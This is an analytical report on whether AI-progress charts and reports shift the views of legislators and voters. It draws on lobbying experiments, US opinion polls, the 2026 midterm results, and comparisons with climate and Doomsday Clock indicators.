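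The other three experiments are closer to what most campaigns do. Lobbyists for colleges emailed research on education funding to about 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support. In two of the experiments, the control group got the same request without the research, so the comparison measured the effect of the research alone. Across those two, legislators who never got the research tweeted support 2.4% of the time, those who got it in one year did so 3.2% of the time, and those who got it in both years did so 1.2% of the time. In the last experiment, nobody tweeted.

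With so few tweets, Camp and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one. They mention an earlier experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying raised legislators' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took a member of the legislator's staff to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol building. In another experiment, by Yan, phone calls from an interest group made no difference, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

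These results are discouraging for anyone who plans to email a report on AI to every member of a legislature, even if they send one every year. However, the lobbyists contacted legislators when the proposals were largely finished and needed only supporters. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have more influence earlier, when legislators decide which problems to take up and what a bill should contain. Campaigns about AI progress mostly aim at this agenda-setting stage, which none of the four experiments tested.

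### Expert evidence and stories

Legislators might also reject information that doesn't suit their party. Nathan Lee's *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021) tested this in a national survey of local and state policymakers in the United States. Lee showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. He compared policymakers who had seen a finding with others who hadn't, and also compared the same people's answers before and after they saw it.

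Policymakers in Lee's study changed their beliefs and policy preferences in the direction of the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Of the results in these experiments, this is the most encouraging for people who make charts and reports, because it suggests that elected officials don't simply dismiss inconvenient facts. A measurement such as METR's time horizon might have the same effect. But Lee used findings that experts had already established, whereas experts still disagree about what the time horizon means for jobs or safety, so they may give legislators different answers. The participants also gave their opinions in a survey, where changing their minds had no consequences.

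Stories did less well in a comparable test. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, surveyed 623 state legislators in late 2019 about public funding for childcare. One group read a plain argument for the funding. Another read the same argument within a story about a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. Others read a shorter version of the story together with the argument, and a control group read nothing.

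The table shows how legislators who read only the full story compared with the control group, on seven-point scales.

| Response | Difference from the control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the childcare policies | −0.27 | No |
| Intention to promote them | −0.36 | Yes, narrowly |
| Agreement with arguments for them | −0.30 | No, narrowly |
| Agreement with arguments against them | +0.42 | Yes |

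"Promote" here meant discussing the policies with colleagues, introducing them for debate or asking staff for a brief. The article's subtitle says that stories can undermine legislators' support, but the fall in support could be due to chance. The figures make it unlikely that the story raised support by more than about 0.15 points. The evidence of a backfire comes from what legislators intended to do and which arguments they accepted. The evidence from any one of these measures is weak, though all four point the same way. Agreement with arguments for the policies fell more among Republicans than among Democrats.

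Winett and colleagues had tested the same messages on the general public in the same autumn, and the story increased support. They suggest that legislators already had records to defend, since most of their legislatures had recently considered childcare, and that legislators may be suspicious of other people's stories because they use stories to win arguments themselves. A campaign can't assume that a message about AI that works in a focus group of voters will also work with legislators.

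These findings don't contradict Schiff and Schiff's. A story can get an office to click without persuading the person who reads it. Winett and colleagues' participants had already agreed to take a survey, so the study couldn't test whether the story would get their attention. AI was also a new subject for most state legislators in 2021, and fewer of them had a position to defend. A sensible campaign might use a story to get a meeting and then present evidence, but no experiment has compared that approach with the alternatives.

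Campaigners also send legislators polls that show voters are worried about AI. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) tested whether state legislators respond to public opinion and concluded that most misjudge it because they don't care to learn what it is. Mildenberger and Stokes found that the congressional staff they surveyed also misjudged their constituents' opinions. If Kalla is right, publishing more polls won't correct such mistakes unless legislators have a reason to read them.

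### Officials' views before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can show how officials' views of AI change over time, but not why. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

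| Share of local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference above about six points, so the overall 18-point rise is almost certainly real. The rise looks larger among Republicans, but the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant.

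Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. Hatz and colleagues also used this question to measure the result of a survey experiment, so what respondents had just read may have influenced some answers.

Most other answers changed little. The researchers found no significant change in how officials expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance or democracy between 2025 and 2050, or in their support for specific policies such as a tax on robots. They could have missed modest changes, because each official saw only some of the questions, including five of the 15 on policies. Still, the pattern resembles that in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, where a message about jobs raised general demand for intervention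 more clearly than support for any one measure.

These surveys can't show that any campaign caused the rise. All the officials lived through the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the press coverage of both, so there was no control group. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences, and because they surveyed different people each time, they can't tell which individuals changed their minds. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May 2023, when the second survey was already under way. METR's time-horizon chart and *AI 2027* came out two years later. To measure a chart's effect, researchers would have to send it to a random half of the officials and survey both halves again some months later.

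The survey by Jacobson and colleagues was published later but uses older data, from December 2021 to early 2022. Only 129 state legislative offices took part, so a result of 50% could be off by nearly nine points either way, even if the offices that replied were typical. Together with case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, the survey showed broad support for AI policy in both parties. The researchers think cooperation between the parties has since become harder because legislators have begun to connect AI with issues that already divide them, lobbyists are better organised, and bills propose stronger measures than the early ones did.

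Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans mostly had similar expectations of AI's effects but different views on policy. Both parties could therefore come to agree about AI progress and still disagree about what to do. Local officials seemed to need better information. Across the two surveys, 52% said they didn't feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% said they did. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which gave them little reason to study the subject.

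## Opinion polls over time and the 2026 US elections

Legislators who want to know how voters feel about AI rely mostly on polls. Pollsters often ask a question only once, but a few organisations have repeated the same question for several years. Their results can show whether opinion changed after METR's chart and *AI 2027* appeared. Nearly all of these repeated polls come from the United States.

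### How worried people are

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the yearly results. The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026 and included 3,488 adults (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

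Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac asked again in a poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026 and published the results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

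| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |

The three series show different trends over the past three years. Pew's figure jumped in 2023 and has hardly moved since, while Gallup's fell by nine points and then rose by eight. Pew's two-point rise in the last year could easily be due to chance, but Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is too large to be explained that way.

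The wording of the questions may explain much of this. In Pew's survey, a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now badly frightened gives the same answer both times, so the flat results since 2023 don't prove that worry stopped growing. In Gallup's survey, 52% chose the middle answer in 2026, which leaves more people who can still move in either direction.

Young adults have become more negative in both series. Park reports that their concern has kept rising, and Semafor reports that nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. Job fears may be part of the reason. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older people to expect AI's economic gains to benefit everyone, but also more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

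Many more people came to expect harm from AI between April 2025 and March 2026, but Quinnipiac's poll casts doubt on the simple explanation that they were noticing more of its effects in their own lives. In both months, 21% said AI affected their daily life a lot, and the share who said it had no effect on them rose slightly, from 14% to 17% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Worry about AI ending humanity has split along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (53% compared with 29%, with Independents at 45%) in a poll of 18–21 September 2026, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but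 concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

If charts and reports had caused the rise simply by informing people, some conservatives should have become more worried too. Party politics is a plausible reason they didn't. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes President Trump as perhaps the only national politician to say positive things about data centres, and his supporters may have followed his lead. But conservatives and liberals also read different media, so the campaigns may have reached mainly liberals.

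### Whether AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Three other organisations had asked similar questions earlier in the year.

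RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the result of a January Fox News poll. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the May figures from YouGov.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
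| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

The table's figures come from four different questions, so the 12-point rise in alarm until May and the seven-point fall afterwards don't necessarily reflect changes in opinion. Pew also let people say they weren't sure, which 16% did. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", more than YouGov found three months later. The polls consistently find that roughly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they can't show whether that share grew during 2026.

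Most Democrats and most Republicans said "too fast" in both polls that break down results by party, but Democrats were more likely to say so. The gap was nine points in YouGov's May poll (77% against 68%) and 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll (76% against 54%). Part of the difference between the two gaps may come from the polls' wording.

The answer "too fast" is also ambiguous in studies of campaigns about AI progress, because people can give it after seeing how quickly time horizons are doubling or because they dislike AI and would call any pace too fast. The question therefore measures concern at least as much as belief about progress.

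Polls on what people expect AI to be able to do, and when, are much rarer. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on long-run global trends, follows two questions that YouGov repeats twice a year: how worried working Americans are about the automation of their jobs, and whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. YouGov doesn't ask for a date in either question, so someone who once expected robots to surpass human intelligence in 2090 and now expects it in 2030 would give the same answer both times.

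Anthropic surveyed its staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the comparison in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Yet the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

If that agreement is real, showing people what today's models can do will not close the gap, because the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve from here. A chart showing several years of doubling is better suited to closing it than a demonstration of the newest model. Anthropic's staff are an unusual group, though. People who expect great things from AI are more likely to apply to work there, and the company benefits if others share their expectations.

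### How high voters ranked AI

In the weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 for the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, many Americans were concerned about AI, but few considered it the country's top problem. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the most important problem facing the country.

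Estimates of AI's salience ranged from below 0.5% to 56%, depending on the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the *New York Times*/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos polls. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the polls by Gallup and by AP-NORC, which surveyed 1,119 adults. Reason cites NBC's October poll, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites NBC's exit poll.

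| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | AI or data centres: under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the US | AI: 3% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | How important data-centre construction is to your vote for Congress | Extremely important: 30% |
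| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Which issues are among the most important to your vote | AI: 35% |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres affected your vote | Crucial or major factor: 56% |

In the poll where people answered in their own words, they had to think of AI unprompted and could name only one issue. The economy led with 22%. In AP-NORC's survey, respondents could pick many issues, and 85% picked the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Those five shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent picked more than three of them. Many voters therefore picked AI as one of several issues, but very few named it as their top one.

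Exit pollsters asked voters directly about AI and data centres. A voter who is angry about a planned data centre may express that anger by calling it a major factor in her vote, even if she would have voted for the same party anyway. The poll shows that many voters cared about the subject when asked, but not how many votes it changed.

These rankings are low but may still be higher than in earlier elections. Reason argues that no one would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024, and Hashim and colleagues find it remarkable that AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and above crime in the *Times*/Siena poll of battleground states. Neither source compares the 2026 answers with answers to the same question in an earlier election, so the size of any rise is unknown.

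Electricity was the AI issue that most clearly affected voters' own budgets. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Quinnipiac found in September that 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

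Reason argues that polls understate AI's importance, since a voter who blames data centres for her electricity bill may tell a pollster that her main issue is the cost of living. That is plausible, but many other things made life more expensive in 2026. A voter can also object to a data centre because of her bill without knowing anything about AI progress, or while believing that AI is a passing fashion.

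### The election results

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Most proposed bans, temporary halts to construction or stricter zoning. Gage counts 40 results against the industry, with Harwood, North Dakota, as the one exception, while Reason counts 39. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a news report on measures in Edgewater, Florida, which wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, which put financial and operational limits on large data-centre companies that want tax breaks.

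These results are strong evidence of opposition to local data centres. They also match Quinnipiac's poll, since nearly every such measure should pass if 72% of people in a typical community are opposed and 21% are in favour. Opponents had also probably already organised in the places that held votes. But ballot measures provide little evidence about salience, because everyone who turns up can vote on them, including people who came because of the economy and had never ranked data centres as an issue.

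Campaign groups with opposing views on AI regulation also spent $72.3 million on candidates, according to Gage. Groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Most of the groups were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit arm of the largest safety network, so some of the money on the safety side came from the industry.

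Leading the Future, the main industry network, lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists, although it had looked unbeatable. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one of the three, the Senate race in South Carolina, as competitive. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the network started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but received no new donations in the last quarter before the election.

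The candidates' party explains these results better than who backed them does. The table includes only the candidates Gage names, so it leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First (safety) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by the safety network.

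Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to make money from the AI industry a political liability, and Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets. Both groups targeted Husted, so the 11 targets were 10 candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the national swing, in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race isn't enough to show that the groups' spending caused it.

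Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. Hashim, in the newsletter Transformer, judges that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also partly credits voters' anxiety about AI. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held.

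The exit polls mostly support Hashim. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of local data centres voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed them and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Neither party had an obvious advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on it, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

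Reason also mentions an analysis of advertising that found Democrats who ran on data centres did worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have used these advertisements in the hardest races, in which case the comparison provides little evidence of whether the advertisements worked.

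The best argument for a larger role is that a few determined voters can decide a close race. Hashim and colleagues cite gun control and abortion as examples, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have still swung elections. In 2026, however, the Democrats won by such wide margins that a small group of voters would have changed few results.

Politicians treated AI as a higher priority than voters did. According to Hashim and colleagues, the House Democrats' campaign committee included AI and data centres in its recommended messages for almost half of the key races, and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending. In one Montana advertisement, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of human extinction. An issue can therefore gain policymakers' attention while voters still rank it low, especially if candidates believe it will soon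 matter more.

### Events that could explain the trends

The table sets the repeated questions against the main events that could have changed people's answers.

| Period | Possible causes | Change in the repeated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT and GPT-4; heads of AI companies sign the statement on extinction (May 2023) | Pew: up 14 points from 2022 to 2023 |
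| March and April 2025 | METR publishes its time-horizon chart; *AI 2027* appears | Pew: 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | The press reports suicides that involved chatbots (August 2025); more people use chatbots; fears about jobs and electricity bills | Quinnipiac: up 11 points |
| Summer to September 2026 | The Hugging Face incident; warnings about rogue AI agents | Quinnipiac: down 2 points since March |
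| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI over harm to minors; debate over a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to pace AI development; election advertising | No later result |

The largest jump in Pew's series came two years before METR's chart and *AI 2027*, so neither can have caused it. Pew's figure then stayed flat while both became well known. Quinnipiac's figure rose in the year after they appeared, but several other explanations fit equally well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who use chatbots had grown from a third in 2024 to about half. Bloomberg Government links the growing worry to companies' huge spending on AI, including a combined $650 billion planned by four of them.

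METR's latest publications came too late to affect any of these polls. METR published its report on the speed of progress at Anthropic in election week (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*) and the new version of its chart on 20 November.

Even if concern had risen just after a chart came out, the timing alone would be weak evidence that the chart caused the rise. If concern were already growing by one point a month for other reasons, a poll taken three months later would find a three-point rise whether or not anyone had looked at the chart.

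The effect of METR's chart on public concern is especially hard to isolate in polls because METR updates the chart when new models come out. When a much better model is released, METR plots a higher point, but millions of people also use the model, newspapers write about it and employers may reconsider hiring. Concern and the chart can therefore rise together even if neither affects the other.

Pollsters also choose when to ask, and a poll taken soon after warnings about AI can catch a peak in worry that would have faded within a month. Quinnipiac presented its September results as following recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described British opinion after a week of similar warnings. However, Quinnipiac found no such peak on the question it had asked before, since the share expecting AI to do more harm than good was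 about the same as in March.

National polls are also too imprecise to detect a campaign's effect on the people it reaches directly. Suppose the million or so early visitors to the *AI 2027* web page were all American adults, and each switched from unworried to worried. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so national concern would have risen by less than 0.4 percentage points. A poll the size of AP-NORC's would include about eight of those visitors. A campaign could show up in national polls only if it reached a much larger audience, for example through news coverage, and its effect would then be hard to separate from that of other news.

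None of these polls appears to have asked people where their views came from. A poll of 6–9 March 2026 comes fairly close, because YouGov compared people by their experience of AI. YouGov (2026) reports that 47% of all respondents expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves. The second group's pessimism can't have come from using AI, so it must have come from elsewhere, such as the news, friends or watching others use it. The comparison doesn't show which, and some of these people may avoid AI because they already dislike it.

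A direct question would have limits too. People often don't know what changed their minds, and may name a source that sounds respectable. Those who remember seeing METR's chart also probably follow AI closely already. Pew and AP-NORC could reduce this last problem because both use standing panels. They could ask the same people about their concern before and after a major report, and compare the changes between those who heard of it and those who didn't. The two groups would still differ in other ways, and only random assignment, as in the survey experiments, can remove those differences.

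## Long-running indicators in climate and nuclear policy

METR's time-horizon chart is less than two years old, which is too short a period for polls to show whether it affects public concern. Climate change and nuclear weapons have had public indicators for much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has published major assessments since 1990. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the American atomic bomb, has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947.

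### What changed American concern about the climate

The share of Americans who told Gallup that they worried a great deal about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, according to Columbia Climate School's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012). The scientific evidence had not weakened in those years, so Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins looked for other explanations in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012).

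They first built an index of public concern for each quarter from 2002 to 2010. It combined 74 surveys, in which six polling organisations had put 14 questions to 84,086 people. The researchers couldn't simply average answers to different questions, so they used a method by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares answers to each question only with earlier answers to the same question. Suppose the share calling climate change a serious problem rises from 60% to 66% in one poll, and the share calling it a major threat rises from 40% to 44% in another. Both have grown by a tenth, so the index also grows by a tenth, even though the two shares differ. Researchers could combine the Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac questions on AI in the same way.

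According to Ohio State University's press release *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), the study's index stayed between 41 and 45 until 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. The climb began in early 2006, a year before the IPCC's 2007 assessment started to appear.

Brulle and colleagues compared five possible causes of changes in national concern about climate change: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy and the behaviour of political leaders. They also controlled for the state of the economy, war deaths and the price of oil. Political leaders had the largest effect, followed by the economy. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress issued more statements in favour of climate action, and fell when Republicans cast more votes against environmental bills. Media coverage also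 affected concern, but the amount of coverage depended mostly on what politicians were doing and on the economy. Extreme weather had no effect.

Major scientific reports and articles in popular science magazines had a small effect, and papers in scientific journals had none. According to Columbia Journalism Review, one of the most important influences was how often *The New York Times* mentioned *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary with former vice president Al Gore. Gore was also a leading Democrat, so the film's effect is hard to separate from the effect of a politician taking a position.

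The model explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but it used at least nine factors to fit only 36 quarters, and a model with that many factors can fit a short series closely without having found the causes. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern, none of the factors remained statistically significant. They rejected this version because, according to the statistical research they cite, it can hide real effects in data like theirs. The choice is defensible, but their conclusions depend on it. Some of the influence may also run the other way, with politicians talking about the climate because voters are already worried.

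A later study compared places instead of calendar quarters. According to NCEL, an American network of state legislators who work on the environment, people's views on climate change between 2008 and 2011 shifted in line with changes in their representative's environmental voting record. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was a coincidence of timing, but districts that turn against climate policy may also elect representatives who vote against it.

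In *The great divide*, Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017) used 145 polls from between 2001 and 2014 to build separate indexes of concern for Democrats and Republicans. The table shows how much concern changed, in standard deviations (a measure of typical variation), when each factor rose by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Factor | Democrats | Republicans |
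|---|---|---|
| Climate stories in *The New York Times* | 0.59* | 0.11 |
| Climate stories in popular science magazines | 0.42* | −0.01 |
| Release of a major climate report | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Gross domestic product | 0.68* | −0.13 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.13 | −0.63* |

Major reports, including the IPCC's, had no detectable effect on either party. Carmichael and colleagues suggest that most people can't easily digest the reports and rely on journalists to interpret them, which would explain why the magazines affected Democrats. But with 54 quarters of data, the study could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.27. The researchers also analysed changes from one quarter to the next, so their test was best at finding a rise that disappears within three months. A lasting rise would have appeared at about half its real size.

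The figures in the table come from separate calculations because there was too little data to test all the factors together. The large figure for *The New York Times* may therefore include the influence of politicians, whose statements this study left out.

### How long a report holds attention

The IPCC published the first part of its sixth assessment on 9 August 2021. Estimates of how much news coverage rose afterwards vary widely. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (2021), a project based at the University of Colorado, found that climate coverage in newspapers around the world was 6.5% higher in August than in July, while radio coverage was 53% higher. Bauer (2021), of a network of climate communicators, estimated that coverage in leading international media was 190% higher than in June and July. Bauer counted only selected topics and outlets, so this estimate is a weaker guide to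 how much news most people saw.

Newspaper coverage grew faster in the following months, when no comparable report appeared. It rose by 19% in September, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Praised Be* (2021), and by another 22% in October, just before governments met in Glasgow for the COP26 climate summit. Coverage jumped by more, 43%, in October 2018, when an earlier IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming came out, but the Media and Climate Change Observatory (2018) attributes that increase partly to hurricanes and typhoons.

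Television coverage of the IPCC's 2021 report faded quickly. The main American news channels gave it more than two hours, according to *Corporate TV News spent over two hours covering landmark climate report* by Media Matters, a progressive watchdog. From 11 to 18 August, the channels ran 95 segments on droughts, storms and other extreme weather, but only 12 mentioned the report (Media Matters, 2021). The IPCC's summary of the whole assessment, published in March 2023, got 14 minutes, according to *Latest IPCC report calling for urgent action on climate change* (Media Matters, 2023).

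Surges in internet searches fade in a similar way. Donner (2013) found that searches about climate change surged when the IPCC reported in September 2013 and were back to normal ten days later. They had stayed higher for several years after the 2007 report, but that period also included Gore's film and "Climategate", the 2009 controversy over hacked emails between climate scientists. Researchers at Oxford and Princeton found that search interest around Climategate fell back within days, according to the University of Oxford's *Climate disputes have little effect on the public, says study*. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that searches for "global warming hoax" were higher in the year before the controversy than in the year after it.

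People who have read about a report have no reason to look it up again, so a fall in searches doesn't mean they have forgotten it or changed their minds back. Polls are a better guide to salience. Every month the polling firm Ipsos asks roughly 1,000 British adults to name the big issues facing the country, without offering a list. The table combines Ipsos' *Public concern about climate change and pollution doubles to a near-record level* (2021) with the firm's later results and figures from The Independent's *Public concern over climate change jumps sharply amid summer of record heat*.

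| Month | Named the environment or climate change | Events |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 21% | |
| July 2021 | 16% | |
| August 2021 | 32% | IPCC report; fires and floods abroad |
| September 2021 | 23% | |
| October 2021 | 24% | |
| November 2021 | 40% | COP26 summit in Glasgow |
| July 2023 | 12% | |
| August 2023 | 25% | Record heat; wildfires in Greece |

The share doubled in the month of the 2021 IPCC report, but part of that was a recovery from an unusually low July. By September it was only two points above its June level, which could easily be chance. The heat and fires of August 2023 raised it by almost as much without a major IPCC report, so fires and floods may account for much of the 2021 increase too. The share reached its highest level since the series began in 1988 at the time of the summit, where governments had to make decisions.

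If AI reports follow this pattern, a yearly volume will raise public attention to AI for a few weeks. A campaign would do better to publish just before a summit or a vote than to rely on the public still thinking about the report six months later.

### Telling people that scientists agree

An experiment can separate the effect of a report from that of other news in the same month, which time series can't do cleanly. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes an experiment with 10,527 people. A third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Another third read both this and that 88% agree climate change is a crisis. The rest formed a control group.

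Before reading anything, participants estimated the scientific consensus at about 85% on average. The table shows how the 97% message changed their answers, compared with the control group. For each effect, the last column shows where the average person who read the message would rank among 100 people in the control group. If the message had no effect, that person would be at 50.

| Response | Effect in standard deviations | Position among 100 |
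|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 |

People learned from the message what scientists think, but their own beliefs and worry hardly changed, and weak evidence suggests that support for action didn't change at all. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to worry or support.

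The samples may understate the message's potential effect. The researchers recruited mostly through social media, 68% of participants had a university degree, and most already accepted climate change. The message corrected more misperceptions among people who had not heard it before, who distrusted climate scientists or who were on the political right, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate.

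That last result is reassuring because Carmichael and colleagues had found signs of a backlash. Republicans became less concerned when PBS, the public broadcaster, covered climate change more. But in the same calculation, they became more concerned, by exactly the same amount, when the commercial networks covered it more. Equal and opposite results like these often arise when two measures rise and fall together and a model can't separate their effects. The experiment, in which a plain statement of fact did not backfire, is better evidence.

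### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock expresses the danger of global catastrophe as a number of minutes or seconds to midnight. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for a magazine cover in 1947 and chose seven minutes largely because it looked right. Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973. Since then, the decision has belonged to a board of experts, which meets twice a year to discuss world events and consults a second board that includes Nobel laureates. The board doesn't calculate the time from data, so outsiders can't repeat the procedure and check the result the way they can with METR's public data.

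The board that sets the Doomsday Clock has taken climate change into account since 2007 and also considers biological threats and new technologies such as AI. The Clock's single number therefore combines dangers that may be moving in opposite directions. In January 2026 the board set it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. In 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, it stood at two minutes. Because so little time is left before midnight, the board now moves the hands by seconds, and it moved them by one second in 2025.

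No published experiment or time series appears to isolate the effect of moving the Doomsday Clock's hands on public opinion or policy. The Clock's history mostly shows policy influencing the Clock. The hands went back to 12 minutes to midnight in 1963, after the treaty banning most nuclear tests, and to 17 minutes in 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to cut their long-range weapons. In January 1981 they moved forward from seven minutes to four, and in June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against the arms race. But newspapers were widely reporting on new missiles and worsening relations with Moscow, which could also explain the march.

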